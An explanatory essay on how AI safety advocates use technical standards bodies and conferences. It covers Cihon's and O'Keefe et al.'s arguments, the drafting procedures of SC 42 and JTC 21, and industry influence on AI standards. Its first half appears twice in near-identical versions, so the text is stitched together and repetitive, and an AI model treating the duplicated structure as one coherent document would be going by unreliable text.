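# Technical standards and conferences as tools for building the field of AI safety

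## Why would people who work on AI safety turn to standards bodies and conferences?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, counts a few dozen people who worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. The field is now too large for its members to settle how they ought to work just by talking to one another, especially when some of them work for competing companies. People who want the field to have settled expectations have therefore looked to conferences and the bodies that write technical standards, both of which older professions already rely on.

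### The basic terms

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge and organise a research or professional field, including its people, venues, funding, shared problems and norms. Philanthropists were doing this long before AI safety existed. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, looked at eight cases, including bioethics and American geriatrics, and concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, conferences and professorships, often work, though eight brief case studies can't support a much stronger claim. The James Irvine Foundation's guide for funders, *The Strong Field Framework*, lists "standards of practice" as one of five components of a strong field.

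A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a field should act, whether or not anyone has written it down or enforces it. For example, testing powerful models for dangerous abilities before release is a norm if most researchers would think badly of a laboratory that didn't do it.

A standard is a written rule that lets many people do the same thing in the same way. For example, ISO 668 fixes the dimensions of shipping containers, so a container packed in one country fits the ships and cranes of another. Most standards are less visible. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites a count of more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop.

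A standards body is an organisation that writes and publishes technical standards by a set procedure. The best known are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard. Strictly, a standard comes from a standards body, but people in AI safety often use the word more loosely, for a company's own safety policy or a signed list of principles. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that it is often unclear which meaning a writer intends.

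A conference is a meeting of a few hours or days where people from different organisations present work, argue about it and get to know one another. Intergovernmental AI summits are different because the people there speak for states.

### What people hope to gain

People who work on AI safety want several things from standards bodies and conferences, including new recruits and cooperation between rival companies. These goals should be assessed separately, because evidence that a conference brings in recruits is not evidence that it makes companies cooperate.

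The most ambitious reason is to help competitors coordinate. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, distinguishes two situations in which a standard might help. In the first, every company gains from following the standard, so nobody has to police it. Telephone manufacturers, for example, benefit from a shared standard because a telephone is more useful if it can call other manufacturers' models. In the second, which game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains from ignoring the standard whatever the others do. A factory saves money by ignoring a pollution limit, for example, although all the factories might prefer clean air. Safety work at an AI company looks more like pollution control, because it takes time and a rival who skips it may get ahead. If so, an agreed standard will work only if somebody checks who follows it and companies benefit from following it.

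Another reason is that standards put good practice in writing. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung discuss this in *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.) Safety practices tend to start out vague and differ from one company to the next. The people who draft a standard have to restate them precisely, and a newcomer can then adopt them without rediscovering each one by trial and error.

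Conferences, more than standards bodies, are mostly what brings new people into the field. 80,000 Hours lists events among the main kinds of field-building and cites a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. But these projects include courses and podcasts as well as meetings, and the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation, acknowledges that people who never got involved are hard to survey, and that a bad first impression can put people off. It adds that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, since they have good alternatives.

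Finally, people want to make a concern respectable, or legitimate in the sociological sense. *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*, following the sociologist Mark Suchman, treats legitimacy as the perceived appropriateness of someone's behaviour within a shared system of norms and beliefs. A worry about advanced AI may sound eccentric when one researcher voices it alone, but it is easier to voice once it has a session at a large conference or a clause in an international standard. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that policymakers will overlook good safety practices because no recognised body has recommended them.

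### Cihon's case for standards

Peter Cihon wrote *Standards for AI Governance* as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He started from the problem of a race in which companies and countries cut corners on safety because they don't trust each other not to. He set aside the option of a new treaty organisation, though it might help, because ISO, IEC and IEEE already existed, had experience of getting experts to agree, and produced standards that governments and companies around the world already used.

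Cihon first argues that standards can build trust between rival laboratories. Complete openness could be dangerous, because it might put powerful systems in careless or hostile hands, but secrecy leaves each laboratory guessing about the others. A public commitment to a known standard lets outsiders learn something about how a laboratory works without receiving the work itself. Cihon also expects small agreements to make bigger ones easier to reach. He cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework agreement that the much stricter Montreal Protocol later built on. However, rivals learn little from a promise that nobody verifies, so his argument about trust depends on having some way to check that laboratories keep their commitments.

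The second claim is that standards could keep attention on safety, including at laboratories with large ambitions and no safety work. Cihon sketches a modest version in which researchers complete a checklist before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will confirm that it behaves as intended. A later version might sort projects by risk and have outsiders certify the dangerous ones, perhaps with real-time monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. He hopes standards would work partly by making these routines a habit through repetition, and he imagines software that asks researchers about safety risks before they can train a model. This is plausible, but he supports it with institutional theory rather than observations of laboratories, and researchers might click through the questions without thinking about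 them.

Cihon's third claim is that once a standard exists, trade rules, government purchasing and large companies' demands on their suppliers can spread it across borders. By 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, and getting one could cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. Firms will therefore sometimes pay a lot to follow a nominally voluntary rule. But the number of certificates measures adoption rather than any effect on pollution, and Cihon himself observes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He likewise expects AI standards to be useful but not a complete solution.

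The pressure to standardise an activity weakens the further it is from an ordinary sale, and for AI safety this may be the most important point in Cihon's report. Customers can demand that a product meet a standard, but nobody buys a laboratory's basic research, and the trade rules that Cihon relies on don't cover it either. A safety standard for basic AI research is therefore the kind he thinks is unlikely to appear unless the AI community works for it.

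When Cihon wrote, the community was mostly absent from standards work. Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into the joint ISO and IEC work on AI, and none were on the British one. He thought AI researchers had the expertise and money to be influential, but lacked up-to-date information about the committees' work and the institutional knowledge to intervene at the right moment.

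### From shared practice to law

A few years later O’Keefe and colleagues renewed Cihon's call and described the route that they had in mind. They identify four steps, which they present as the rough pattern in the United States:

1. Safety experts in industry, connected by loose and informal networks, develop practices and converge on the ones that seem to work.
2. A private standards body turns some of those practices into standards, through a formal process that aims at consensus and includes safeguards such as a right of appeal.
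3. Lawmakers or regulators who want to require safety measures refer to the standard instead of inventing their own.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise standards across countries, so that a practice from one country can end up shaping behaviour in others.

O'Keefe and colleagues present this mainly as a description of how safety rules come about, not necessarily as the best way to make them. The order also varies. In the European Union, legislators commonly pass a law in general terms first and leave standards bodies to fill in the detail. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a standard can be worth having even if it never gets past the second step, because outsiders can use it as a minimum when judging a developer.

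Conferences belong to the first step because an informal network needs somewhere to meet. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend forums in which safety staff from different organisations can compare practices and lessons before anyone tries to standardise them. Nobody at such a meeting has to vote on a text, so people can describe a method that only partly works or change their minds. Standards bodies belong to the second step, when a committee must agree on wording clear enough for an outsider to follow.

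Standards bodies and conferences also differ in law. Competitors who meet to discuss what they will and won't do have to worry about antitrust rules. American law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so rival laboratories can work together and agree on safety practices with less legal risk in a standards body than at a conference. Conferences are less formal, which makes them better for finding out which practices work.

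The steps also depend on each other. If safety researchers haven't agreed on anything, a standards committee has no consensus to write down and will work from whatever its members bring. O'Keefe and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of finding the technical solutions first and expecting to add the standards afterwards. A standards body suited to AI safety might take several years to build.

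Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define field-configuring events as temporary gatherings that both reflect and shape the development of a profession, technology, market or industry. Such an event brings people of different backgrounds and organisations to one place for a few hours or days, with some ceremony and time for unplanned conversation. They exchange information, work out together what it means, and leave with contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere. Lampel and Meyer expect events in a young field to deal with definitions, practices and standards, and events in a mature field to focus more on reinforcing what members already believe. Some events have a strong mandate, meaning that the field accepts their authority, while those with a weak mandate influence the field only through the people who happen to meet there. The concept's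 six defining features describe the form of a meeting and not its result, so almost any academic conference would qualify, even one that had no effect on its field.

### The doubts

AI moves quickly, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that setting standards is slow and bureaucratic, though they think many government processes are worse. Commenting on their post, Cihon raised a related difficulty that seems to me harder to answer than delay.

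## Why would people who work on AI safety turn to standards bodies and conferences?

AI safety is a young field of research and policy work that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, counts a few dozen people who worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. A thousand people can't settle how they ought to work just by talking to one another, as a few dozen can, especially when some of them work for competing companies. So people who want the field to have settled expectations have looked to the bodies that write technical standards and to conferences, both of which older professions already rely on.

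### The basic terms

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge and organise a research or professional field: its people, venues, funding, shared problems and norms. Philanthropists were doing this long before AI safety existed. *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) looked at eight cases, including bioethics and American geriatrics, and concluded that obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, conferences and professorships, often work. Eight brief case studies can't support a much stronger claim. *The Strong Field Framework*, the James Irvine Foundation's guide for funders, lists "standards of practice" as one of five components of a strong field.

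A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a field should act, whether or not anyone has written it down or enforces it. For example, testing powerful models for dangerous abilities before release is a norm if most researchers would think badly of a laboratory that did not do it.

A standard is a written rule that lets many people do the same thing in the same way. For example, ISO 668 sets the dimensions of shipping containers, so a container from one country fits the ships and cranes of another. Most standards are less visible. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, cites a count of more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop.

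A standards body is an organisation that writes and publishes such rules by a set procedure. The best known are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) and IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard. In the strict sense, a standard comes from a standards body, but people in AI safety often use the word more loosely, for a company's own safety policy or a signed list of principles. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes the fair criticism that it is often unclear which meaning a writer intends.

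A conference is a meeting of a few hours or days where people from different organisations present work, argue about it and get to know one another. Intergovernmental AI summits are different because attendees speak for states.

### What people hope to gain

People in AI safety want several things from standards bodies and conferences. These goals are worth considering separately, because evidence that a conference brings in recruits doesn't show that it makes rival companies cooperate.

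The most ambitious reason is to coordinate competitors. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, distinguishes two situations in which a standard might help. In the first, every company gains from following the standard, so nobody has to police it. Telephone manufacturers, for example, gain from a shared standard because a telephone is more useful when it can call other models. The second situation is what game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each factory saves money by ignoring a pollution limit whatever the other factories do, although all of them might prefer clean air. Safety work at an AI company looks more like pollution control, because it takes time and a rival who skips it may get ahead. If that is right, agreeing on a standard won't be enough, and somebody will also have to check who follows it and make sure that companies benefit from doing so.

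Standards also put good safety practices in writing. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung discuss this in *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.) Safety practices tend to start out vague and differ between companies. The people who draft a standard have to state them precisely, so newcomers can adopt them without rediscovering each one by trial and error.

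Conferences, more than standards bodies, are used to recruit people into AI safety. 80,000 Hours includes events among its examples of field-building, and reports a survey of several hundred people in the field by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. However, these projects include far more than conferences, and the survey reached only people who had joined the field. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation, acknowledges that people who never got involved are hard to survey. It adds that a bad first impression can put people off, and that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage because they have good alternatives.

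People who work on AI safety also want to make their concerns respectable. Sociologists call this legitimacy, which *Legitimacy and Field Configuring Events*, following a 1995 definition by Suchman, treats as the perceived appropriateness of someone's behaviour within a shared system of norms and beliefs. A researcher who is alone in voicing a worry about advanced AI may sound eccentric, but the worry is easier to voice once it has a session at a large conference or a clause in an international standard. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that policymakers will overlook good safety practices because too few people have worked to refine, recommend and legitimate them.

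### Cihon's case for standards

Peter Cihon wrote *Standards for AI Governance* as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. One of his main fears was a race in which countries and companies cut corners on safety to get ahead. He looked to ISO, IEC and IEEE, and set aside the possibility that a new treaty organisation might help. These bodies already existed, had experience of getting experts to agree, and produced standards that governments and companies around the world already used.

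Cihon first argues that standards could build trust between rival laboratories. Complete openness could be dangerous if it meant publishing the most advanced systems, while secrecy leaves each laboratory guessing about the others. A public commitment to a known standard lets outsiders learn something about how a laboratory works without giving them the work itself. Cihon also expects small agreements to prepare the ground for bigger ones, as when states built the Montreal Protocol on the framework of the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. But rivals learn little from a commitment that nobody verifies, so the argument about trust depends on having a way to check compliance.

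The second claim is that standards could keep attention on safety, including at laboratories with large ambitions and no safety work. Cihon sketches a modest version in which researchers complete a checklist before starting a project, recording exactly what the system should do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will confirm that it behaves as intended. A later version might sort projects by risk and have outsiders certify the dangerous ones, perhaps with real-time monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware. He hopes that repetition would make these routines habitual, and he imagines software that asks researchers about safety risks before they can train a model. This is plausible, but he supports it with institutional theory rather than observations of laboratories, and researchers might click through the questions without considering them.

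Cihon's third claim is that once a standard exists, trade rules, government purchasing and large companies' demands on their suppliers can spread it across borders. In 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates for ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, and getting one could cost more than $100,000 per facility. So firms will sometimes pay a lot to follow a nominally voluntary rule. But the number of certificates measures adoption rather than pollution, and Cihon observes that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He expects AI standards, likewise, to be useful but not a complete solution.

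Cihon's most important point for AI safety may be that the pressure to standardise an activity weakens the further it is from an ordinary sale. Customers can demand that a product meet a standard, but nobody buys a laboratory's basic research, and the trade rules that Cihon describes don't cover it either. A standard for safety in basic AI research is therefore the kind that Cihon thinks is unlikely to appear unless the AI community works for it.

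When Cihon wrote, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations taking part in the American committee that feeds into the joint ISO and IEC work on AI, and none took part in the British one. He thought AI researchers had the expertise and money to be influential, but lacked up-to-date information about what the committees were doing and the institutional knowledge to intervene successfully.

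### From shared practice to law

A few years later O’Keefe and colleagues renewed Cihon's call and described the route that they had in mind. It has four steps, which they present as the rough pattern in the United States:

1. Safety experts in industry, who know each other through loose and informal networks, develop practices and converge on some of them.
2. A private standards body turns some of those practices into standards, through a formal process that aims at consensus and includes safeguards such as a chance to appeal.
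3. Lawmakers or regulators who want to require safety measures refer to the standard instead of inventing their own.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise standards across countries, so that a practice from one country can end up shaping behaviour in others.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that this mainly describes where safety rules come from, and is not necessarily the best way to make them. The order also varies. In the European Union, legislators commonly pass a law in general terms first and leave standards bodies to fill in the detail. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a standard can be worth having even if no law ever refers to it, because outsiders can use it as a minimum when judging a developer.

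Conferences help with the first step, building an informal network, by giving people somewhere to meet. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend forums in which safety staff from different organisations can compare practices and lessons before anyone tries to standardise them. Participants don't have to vote on a text, so they can describe a method that only partly works or change their minds. Standards bodies belong to the second step, in which a committee must agree on wording precise enough for an outsider to follow.

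The law also treats conferences and standards bodies differently. Competitors who meet to compare practices have to take care not to break antitrust rules, but American law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting. This makes a standards committee a less risky place for rival laboratories to agree on safety practices, though a conference may be the better place to find out which practices work.

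A standards committee can't write down a consensus that doesn't exist, so if safety researchers haven't agreed on anything, it will work from whatever ideas its members bring. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of finding technical solutions first and expecting to add standards afterwards. If the existing standards bodies don't suit AI safety, they expect that fixing them or building a new one would take several years.

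Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define field-configuring events as temporary gatherings that both encapsulate and shape the development of a profession, technology, market or industry. Such an event brings people from different backgrounds and organisations to one place for a few hours or days, leaves room for unplanned conversation and includes some ceremony. Those present exchange information, work out together what it means, and leave with contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere. Lampel and Meyer expect these events to deal with definitions, practices and standards in a young field, and to put more effort into reinforcing what members already believe in a mature one. Some events have a strong mandate because the field accepts their authority, while those with a weak mandate influence the field only through the people who happen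 to meet there. The concept's defining features describe the form of a meeting and not its result, so almost any academic conference would qualify, including one that had no effect on its field.

### The doubts

Standards take time to develop, while AI changes quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the process is slow and bureaucratic, but think many government processes are worse. In a comment on their post, Cihon raised a related problem that a faster process might not solve. Standards mostly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, and rarely influence the leaders themselves. This matters much more for AI safety than for container sizes, because many people in the field worry most about the leading developers' newest systems. Cihon thought the problem could be overcome, perhaps with a standards body devoted to AI safety.

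Another commenter was more pessimistic, arguing that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe, so the paperwork would distract careful developers and let careless ones take the lead. Someone else replied that standards could be useful without solving the central technical problem, because they could still guide research or provide a basis for international monitoring. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the danger comes from the leading developer or from those behind it.

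Another worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Industry employees already fill many of the seats in standards bodies, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries as short of the money and time to take part, while the staff of large technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week (presumably a combined figure for several people). Bryson had co-written a much-cited 2017 article on standards for ethical design, but in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (2023) she was concerned that standards too often served as instruments of regulatory capture. This concern is in tension with Cihon's complaint that the leading laboratories stayed away. Their experts know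 the most about the technology, so persuading them to join the committees makes the drafts better informed, but it also makes capture more likely because their employers have the most to gain from weak rules.

A company may also adopt a standard on paper without changing what it does, which sociologists call decoupling. Schiff thinks this risk is greatest for standards that require a procedure, such as an impact assessment, but no particular result. An auditor can much more easily confirm that an assessment exists than that it changed a decision. If a standard instead requires a measurable result, companies can game the measurement. Adopting formal AI standards at all is the exception rather than the rule, according to ITU.

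Meetings can also fail quietly. Lampel and Meyer stress that organisers often don't get the result they planned, and they recount a conference at which foundation officers withdrew their support from the convener and gave it to a rival organisation. *On Melting Summits* follows a series of United Nations climate conferences and asks why they brought no meaningful solutions. Those were negotiations between states, so they are weak evidence about a workshop for machine-learning researchers, but they show that a field can meet repeatedly and with great publicity without solving its central problem. A research workshop could similarly be well attended and have good talks, yet leave everyone working on the same projects as before.

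## Who writes an AI standard, and by what procedure?

How easily companies can capture an AI standard depends on who drafts it and who votes on it, and these are often different people. In ISO, IEC and their European counterparts, only countries vote, each through a national standards body such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. The national body also appoints experts to the committees. Most of these experts work for companies, universities or other organisations, which usually pay for their time.

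### From proposal to publication in SC 42

SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee that writes international standards on AI. Like other ISO and IEC committees, it follows a shared rulebook called the ISO/IEC Directives. A new standard usually takes about three years and goes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** Somebody submits a new work item proposal, with a scope, a justification and at least an outline of the text. National standards bodies can do this, as can other committees and some partner organisations, but a company or a lone researcher has to persuade one of them to act. The countries that take an active part in SC 42 then vote, usually over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve and at least five must offer experts, so a proposal can fail even if most countries like it.
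2. **Working draft.** The experts form a working group and write the text. Nobody votes yet, and the experts take part as individuals instead of speaking for their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** The working group sends its draft to the national bodies, which usually have eight weeks to comment. It revises the text, sometimes more than once, until the leaders of SC 42 judge that there is consensus.
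4. **Enquiry ballot.** Every national body in ISO and IEC can now vote, including those that took no part in SC 42. The ballot usually lasts twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the active SC 42 members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without a technical reason.
5. **Publication.** If the ballot leads to technical changes, countries vote again on a final draft, which they can accept or reject but no longer rewrite. Otherwise ISO and IEC can publish the standard straight away.

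ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Members don't have to be unanimous. The people who run the meetings have some discretion, because someone has to decide which issues are substantial and which interests are important. A single safety researcher might object to every draft without preventing consensus, but several national delegations with the same objection would probably prevent it.

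Countries send their comments in a table. In each row they identify a clause, explain the problem and propose new wording, and the working group records its decision alongside. A vague objection is therefore easy to dismiss. Someone who thinks a draft neglects the danger of a model deceiving its testers, for example, has to find the clause on testing and write the missing sentence.

The votes come late, when most of the text is already settled. Some of the best evidence about the earlier stages comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. The investigation draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, several of them anonymous. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often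 begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A company has less to change if the standard ends up close to its internal policy. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and that at most five write the text.

### How JTC 21 differs

JTC 21 drafts European standards on AI for CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Its procedure resembles SC 42's. Working groups write a draft, and the national bodies put it out to public enquiry and then hold a formal vote. Countries can ignore an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC have to adopt a European one and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

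A more important difference is that much of JTC 21's work supports a law. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and in 2025, after the Act had passed, it replaced that request. A European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning they count as meeting the legal requirement it covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission cited the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, in 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

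The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but it can refuse to cite a standard, which would remove most companies' reason for using it. The Commission listed seven officials who follow the committee as observers in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. They attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems, but do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The criteria include whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat the tests. The reviewers found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

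JTC 21 also draws heavily on SC 42. According to 2023 CEN-CENELEC figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled an international text. A researcher who attends only the European meetings may therefore arrive after SC 42 has settled much of the wording.

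Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026) reports that European standards take about six years on average and that the Commission now proposes to cut this to four. JTC 21 had much less time and fell behind. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 to speed up the standards for the AI Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might publish its own guidance to fill the gap.

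### IEEE and NIST

IEEE works mainly through individuals and organisations instead of national delegations. In many of its working groups, anyone with a relevant interest can join and help write the text. A separate group then votes on the finished draft. To pass, at least 75% of that group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of the votes cast must be in favour. Voters must belong to the IEEE Standards Association or pay a fee for the ballot. A safety researcher can take part in drafting much more easily at IEEE than at ISO, but an IEEE standard doesn't have the backing of national votes, and JTC 21's general agreement to give priority to ISO's work has no equivalent for IEEE's.

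NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency and not a standards body in the sense used here. It mostly publishes guidance, such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Its staff consult the public and then decide the content themselves, without a ballot.

NIST can also influence standards by supplying a draft. In 2025 it began a pilot of "zero drafts", in which its staff collect ideas from the public, write a preliminary standard and offer it to a standards body. Early topics included the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets. The committee that receives a zero draft can change or reject it under its usual procedure, but the draft gives members something to work from, which is valuable if Shrishak is right about empty pages.

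In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision. It covers security, how agents prove their identity, and how agents from different companies work together. Some of this matters for safety, because an operator can't easily stop or investigate an agent that nobody can identify. But the initiative is also meant to encourage adoption and support American industry.

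### Where a safety researcher can act

The most direct way into ISO or JTC 21 is through a national committee, often called a mirror committee because it follows the international committee's work. Its members agree on the national position and can be appointed as experts. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that joining requires paying a membership fee to the national body and then asking to be part of its delegation. Experts also usually pay for their own travel and hotels.

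For a small organisation, finding the time may be harder than paying the fee. Someone from a non-profit said that it took nine months just to get access to the documents, and that some of the other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said that collecting her members' feedback and participating actively in meetings was a full-time job. A research group that sends someone for a few days a year is unlikely to influence the drafting much.

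AI safety organisations can attend standards meetings as members of national delegations. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) records that representatives of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, did so at JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, which had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Their attendance alone doesn't show that SaferAI changed a standard.

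An organisation can also seek a formal partnership with a committee, called a liaison. Liaison organisations can usually send experts and comment on drafts, but can't vote. In Europe, four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses have a related status under EU law, which guarantees them a part in standard-setting and makes them eligible for public money. According to the European Commission, their annual grants average €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants cover all their standards work, not just AI, but they give some idea of what sustained participation costs. None of the four was created to represent AI safety, so a safety organisation would normally have to find its own money.

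A seat without a vote can still be useful. Small Business Standards leads the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS has the same legal status but seems mostly to monitor the work. The arrangement also applies only in Europe. Dornier pointed out that these organisations don't automatically get into ISO and IEC meetings, and that attending both the European and international meetings would require twice the resources.

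Written comments take the least effort. Anybody can respond to a public enquiry through a national standards body, and NIST accepts comments directly. A researcher could prepare a useful response in a few days. But an enquiry happens near the end of the process, so it suits a precise correction much better than a proposal to rethink the standard.

While NIST was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, Tony Barrett, a risk researcher affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, published detailed guidance on catastrophic risks with several colleagues for NIST to use. After the framework came out, he helped write a supplement applying it to general-purpose models. This took far more work than an ordinary comment, but it gave NIST and companies text they could adopt without first having to turn a general worry about AI into a procedure.

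The finished framework includes advice to safely stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present. This is close to what Barrett and his colleagues wanted, but more than 240 organisations contributed to the framework, and others may have asked for something similar.

Governments could also send their own safety experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes this for the government institutes that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These institutes have technical staff, contacts in industry and public funding, so they avoid many of the problems that keep non-profits away. The paper suggests three groups they could work in: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that also includes China, and a fully global one. A smaller group could probably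 agree faster, but its standards would have less claim to be international. An institute's priorities can also change with its government. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now runs the work on agents.

### An objection that changed a standard

The committees don't publish their comment tables, so outsiders can rarely trace a comment from its author to the final text. The closest they can come is in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation. As a management system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process, not for the result its product must reach. When JTC 21 needed a standard for the quality management required by Article 17 of the AI Act, some participants wanted to use 42001. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate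 Europe Observatory that the push came from the United States and large technology companies.

Other experts objected that ISO 42001 was about organisations, while the AI Act was about products. They also objected to the definition of risk, because ISO defines it by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a company sells software that unfairly rejects some job applicants and thinks of risk in terms of its own objectives, it might weigh the harm to those applicants against its profit from the software. One expert said the ISO definition would have allowed this kind of trade-off.

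JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through the text line by line, following the international standard where it could and departing from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at ISO, but they offered no proof. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited both the international standard and the European one, so the companies that had favoured 42001 kept a role in the drafting.

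The objectors won the main point when the European Commission, in a separate assessment, ruled 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. In 2026, the Commission cited JTC 21's replacement quality management standard, EN 18286.

The Commission's position probably mattered a lot, because companies couldn't get the legal benefit they wanted from a standard it wouldn't cite. The expert added that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in connection with the European law. A safety researcher who raised a similar objection in SC 42 would have had no regulator prepared to reject the text.

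### Counting the companies

Corporate Europe Observatory also tried to find out who belongs to JTC 21, and identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) belonged to none of these groups. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations.

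CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, so the investigators searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom others had clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. They couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. The Commission had told them that more than 200 experts took part, so they must have missed more than a quarter.

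Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online, which seems too confident. A consultant may win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, whereas a civil servant has little to gain from it. There may also be biases in the other direction, for example if campaigners post more than engineers do. Journalists can also lose details when they repeat the figures. Euronews (2025) reported at least three representatives from Google, but the original count included one current employee and two people who had recently left the company.

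In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed members, and the European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count, but the results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" might include some of the consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with industry. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in writing that industry still represented the majority. It also told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics. The survey therefore does not refute the 55% figure, which is best treated as a rough estimate.

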